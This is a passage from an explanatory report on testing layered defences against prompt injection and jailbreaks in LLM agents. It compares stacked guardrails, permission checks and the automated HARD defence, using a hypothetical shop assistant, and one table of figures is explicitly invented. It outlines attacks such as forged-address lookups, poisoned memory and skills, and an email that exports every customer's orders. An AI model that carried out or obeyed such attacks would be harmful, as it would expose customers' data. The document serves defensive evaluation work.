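Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers. They placed seven safeguards around two older open models and tested them with jailbreaks, not prompt injections. They mainly argue that attacking each layer separately does not measure how well the whole stack resists attack. For example, a tester might get one email past the shop's guardrail and a different email past its policy check, though neither email would get past both.

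One safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and replies, blocked nearly everything in the main test, so the researchers also tested the other six without it. Based on tests of each safeguard on its own, 47 per cent of attacks on the more easily attacked model were expected to get through all six. When the researchers attacked the six together, 57 per cent got through. The best of the six let through 65 per cent on its own, so combining them helped, but less than expected. None of the four pairs the researchers assembled blocked more attacks than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

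The full stack of seven safeguards also refused more harmless requests than the separate tests implied, 83 per cent instead of 60 per cent. Of 100 such requests, it refused 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Some layers rewrite the prompt, which changes both the model's answer and what the other layers receive.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did not find that any pair of safeguards shared a weakness. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62 between the harmful requests that succeeded in each, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Excluding pairs that contained the strongest safeguard, the difficulty of each request accounted for 71 per cent of the association.

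These results are compatible with Yang's. Most of the seven safeguards stopped hardly any adaptive attacks, and none was a handwritten rule about which actions to allow. The strongest safeguard let through 3 per cent of one kind of attack and 19 per cent of another, so its success depended heavily on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite research in which attackers defeated whole safeguard pipelines.

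### Combinations that use different information

A guardrail and a permission check should share fewer failures than two guardrails, because rewording an email doesn't change the sender's customer number. The table applies this reasoning to the shop. Its entries are inferences from how the controls work, since Yang did not test permission checks of this kind.

| Combination | Information used | Attack that could pass both |
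|---|---|---|
| Two guardrails on incoming email | The wording, twice | An injection in unfamiliar wording |
| Guardrail and policy check on lookups | The wording, and whose orders the assistant requests | An ordinary question from a forged address |
| Policy check on lookups and fixed rule on recipients | Whose orders the assistant requests, and where the reply goes | An ordinary question from a customer's stolen email account |

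The forged address is the most useful case. An email from a forged address asking "Where is my parcel?" contains no injection, so the guardrail has nothing to detect. If the application trusts the address, the policy check also allows the lookup. A rule that replies go only to the address on the customer's account would send the answer to the real customer instead of the attacker, whereas adding another guardrail would not help.

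### Removing one layer at a time

Most researchers who build layered defences measure each layer by removing or isolating it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found this approach in 16 of the 19 defences they reviewed. Such tests can show which layer matters for which attack. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a defence with three checks. Without its suitability check, 38.95 per cent of direct injections succeeded. Removing the taint check, which looks for actions triggered by outside content, had more effect on indirect injections, and 13.33 per cent of those succeeded. Testers who tried only one type of attack could have discarded a check they needed.

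Testing a defense by removing one layer at a time can undervalue backup layers. In the main tests in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, neither the full stack nor the output filter alone leaked anything, so removing any other layer would probably have made no difference. But when the researchers removed the filter, the remaining layers still limited leaks to 23 in 5,000 attacks, which suggests they would be useful if the filter failed.

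The test also needs attacks hard enough to get past some of the defenses. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that every defended version blocked every fixed attack, so its results can't show what each additional layer contributes.

Testing every combination of layers gives a fuller answer. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tested all seven combinations of three layers. The three together let through 11.3 per cent of attacks, less than any two of them. It is also useful to measure how many attacks a layer stops after the others have failed. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a final check on the model's replies stopped about 60 per cent of such attacks.

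Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out that "switching off" a layer can mean several things. They studied Barbican, a gateway their group built. Its early stages handle clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a classifier, and the gateway blocks anything still unresolved at the end. When they removed the classifier, between 12 and 674 of the 25,000 decisions changed, depending on what happened to the inputs it would have judged.

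They then left the classifier in place but replaced its verdicts with a constant answer. This showed that its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions. The gateway usually blocked uncertain inputs even if the classifier called them harmless. In the normal run, the classifier called such inputs harmless 1,342 times, and the gateway released only 12 of them.

The block at the end had also hidden a fault in the classifier, which was splitting text into tokens incorrectly. Neither repairing this nor installing a much stronger classifier changed the gateway's results much. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose an automatic check for such cases. It replaces a stage's verdicts with fixed or random ones and raises an alarm if the test results stay the same, because that means the real verdicts have no effect.

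### From a red-team finding to a permanent repair

The three practices can also support one another over time. Suppose the shop's red team discovers on Monday that the audit email can export every customer's orders. That afternoon, an operator adds a virtual patch that blocks any lookup without a customer number. By Thursday, developers have rewritten the lookup function to take the customer's identity from the application's own records. The testers then switch off the virtual patch in an isolated copy of the application and resend the email. If the attack still fails, the repair works without the patch, and they add the email to the regression suite.

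Real attacks can also inform testing. If the guardrail blocks one, the testers can replay it in the copy with the guardrail off. If the policy check stops it, the shop had a second line of defence. If nothing stops it, only the guardrail prevented a breach, and developers have an urgent repair to make even though no customer was harmed. Xu and colleagues, in their survey of agent security, similarly describe using data from real defences to train more robust agents.

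However, blocked attacks are a biased sample, because attacks that every layer misses produce no alert. A company that takes all its new tests from production alerts would keep improving against attacks it can already detect.

### HARD, a defence that revises itself

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this exchange. Its system, HARD, leaves the agent's model unchanged and revises two defences around it: a written security policy that the model receives with each task, and a gate, which is a set of rules that can block a tool call before it runs.

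Each round starts with attacks on a set of training tasks. An LLM reads the record of every failure and assigns the failure to one of the two defences. If stopping the attack requires judgement about intent or authority, the policy is changed. If the attack used a dangerous command with a recognisable form, a gate rule is added. Another LLM call writes these revisions, working through the failures in batches of eight. It is instructed to write general principles and not to memorise details of the test tasks. The researchers measure the result on separate tasks from the same collection.

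The table gives attack success rates as percentages. In the memory and skill tests, the attacker has already planted something harmful in the agent's stored memory or in an add-on it uses. The attackers in the last two rows adapt to the agent's responses.

| Attack | No added defence | Best handwritten defence | HARD, policy only | HARD, gate only | HARD, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 66.3 | 36.1 | 16.9 | 53.0 | 12.1 |
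| Indirect injection | 20.5 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9 | 36.5 | 32.7 | 30.8 | 13.9 |
| Poisoned skill | 60.5 | 39.5 | 12.3 | 45.7 | 7.4 |
| Attacker who revises the request | 36.1 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 26.5 |
| Attacker who spreads it over many steps | 30.9 | 24.1 | 4.8 | 26.5 | 12.1 |

The two defences seem to complement each other against poisoned memory. If they failed independently on attacks that would otherwise work, their separate results would imply a combined rate of about 15.8 per cent, close to the measured 13.9. But in the last row, the combination did worse than the policy alone. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the gate blocked obvious attacks during training, which reduced the pressure to develop general principles in the policy. Neither comparison cleanly tests whether the defences fail together, because HARD produced a different policy and gate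 when it developed them together.

Its advantage over handwritten defences shrank when attackers could revise their requests. If the adaptive tests used the same 83 tasks as the direct-injection test set, the success rates of 26.5 and 30.1 per cent correspond to 22 and 25 successes, a difference of only three.

HARD can also make an agent less useful. During memory attacks, the agent completed 57.8 per cent of its users' tasks with no added defence, but only 7.2 per cent when GPT-5.5 wrote the revisions, even though it still did well on tasks with no attack. For indirect injection, the shop's main concern, task completion under attack fell from 24.2 per cent with no added defence to 17.8 per cent with both parts of HARD.

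Some of the paper's figures conflict. The text gives a success rate of 6.7 per cent for poisoned memory, but the results table gives 13.9 per cent. The paper also describes its results as averages of four runs in one place and as the results of a single run in another. The large improvements on fixed attacks are promising, but the small differences need an independent test.

### How the exchange can go wrong

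Rules written after an attack may fit that attack too closely. If the shop blocks the phrase "an audit is under way", the attacker can call it an inspection instead. HARD's instructions are meant to avoid this, but when attackers revised their requests, its gate lowered their success rate by only 3.6 percentage points. Before accepting a new rule, testers should try it on new variants of the attack and a sample of ordinary emails.

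A virtual patch can also end up replacing the repair. Once the patch blocks the attack, fixing the flaw seems less urgent, and after a year nobody may remember why the patch exists. Someone may then delete it to reduce false positives. The team can prevent this by giving each patch an owner and a review date, and by keeping the finding open until the attack fails without the patch.

Runtime protection may also hide the weakness from testers. If the guardrail blocks all their emails, they never learn that the lookup function accepts a missing customer number. They might report that the function is safe, although no attack reached it.

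The records that make this exchange possible may contain private data. A blocked email could include a real customer's name, address and complaint, and a log of tool calls could contain her orders. Testers seldom need these details, since the structure of the attack is usually enough. The shop should replace them with invented ones before adding an attack to the regression suite, then rerun the attack to check that it still works. The shop should also limit who can read the original logs and how long it keeps them.

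### Testing the assistant with each layer switched off

The shop should first attack the assistant with every layer on, because that is the system a real attacker faces. It should then repeat the attacks with each layer switched off in turn. These repeat tests must run on an isolated copy with invented customers, because a live assistant without its policy check could hand real orders to anyone who attacked it during the tests.

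The figures below are invented, but they show what the extra tests can add.

| Layers switched off | Successful attacks out of 3,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Guardrail | 0 |
| Output check | 2 |
| Policy check | 140 |
| Policy check and guardrail | 900 |

The fourth result shows that the assistant depends heavily on the policy check, so one mistake in that code could expose customers' orders. The first result alone would suggest that the assistant is robust. Developers could reduce its dependence on the policy check by giving it a database account that can read only the current customer's orders. The last row shows that the guardrail stops most of the attacks that would succeed if the policy check failed, although it appears to do nothing while the check works. The shop may therefore decide to keep the guardrail, provided it doesn't turn away too many customers.

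Testers should search for new attacks in each configuration, because emails designed to get past the guardrail may not be the most effective attacks once it is removed. They should also record what happens to requests the missing layer would have judged, and run tests with that layer's verdict fixed as well as with it removed.

The record of each call should include the exact model that answered. For one judge in Yang's tests, a service ran 50 of 112 batches on a different model from the one requested. Without these records, Yang could have mistaken a change of model for a difference between test sets.

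### Joint miss rates under adaptive attack

Yang measured joint failures in agents but didn't use an adaptive attacker, while Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers but tested single-message jailbreaks on older models. To settle whether combined layers fail together, researchers would have to measure joint failures under adaptive attack in a current agent that has a guardrail and a fixed permission check.

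The attackers would know how both defences work and could revise their attacks after each attempt. They would target each layer alone and then the complete system. In the isolated copy, the researchers would record both layers' verdicts on every attempt, even after one had blocked it. They would spread the attempts across many separate goals and measure how many legitimate tasks the agent completed in each configuration.

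Suppose the guardrail misses 30 per cent of 5,000 attempts against the complete system, and the permission check misses 2 per cent. If the two layers failed independently, about 30 attacks would get through. If the guardrail missed everything that the permission check missed, 100 would get through, and the guardrail would stop no additional attacks. With a result near 30, both layers would be worth paying for if the guardrail caused few false alarms. With a result near 100, the guardrail's budget would be better spent on tighter permissions.
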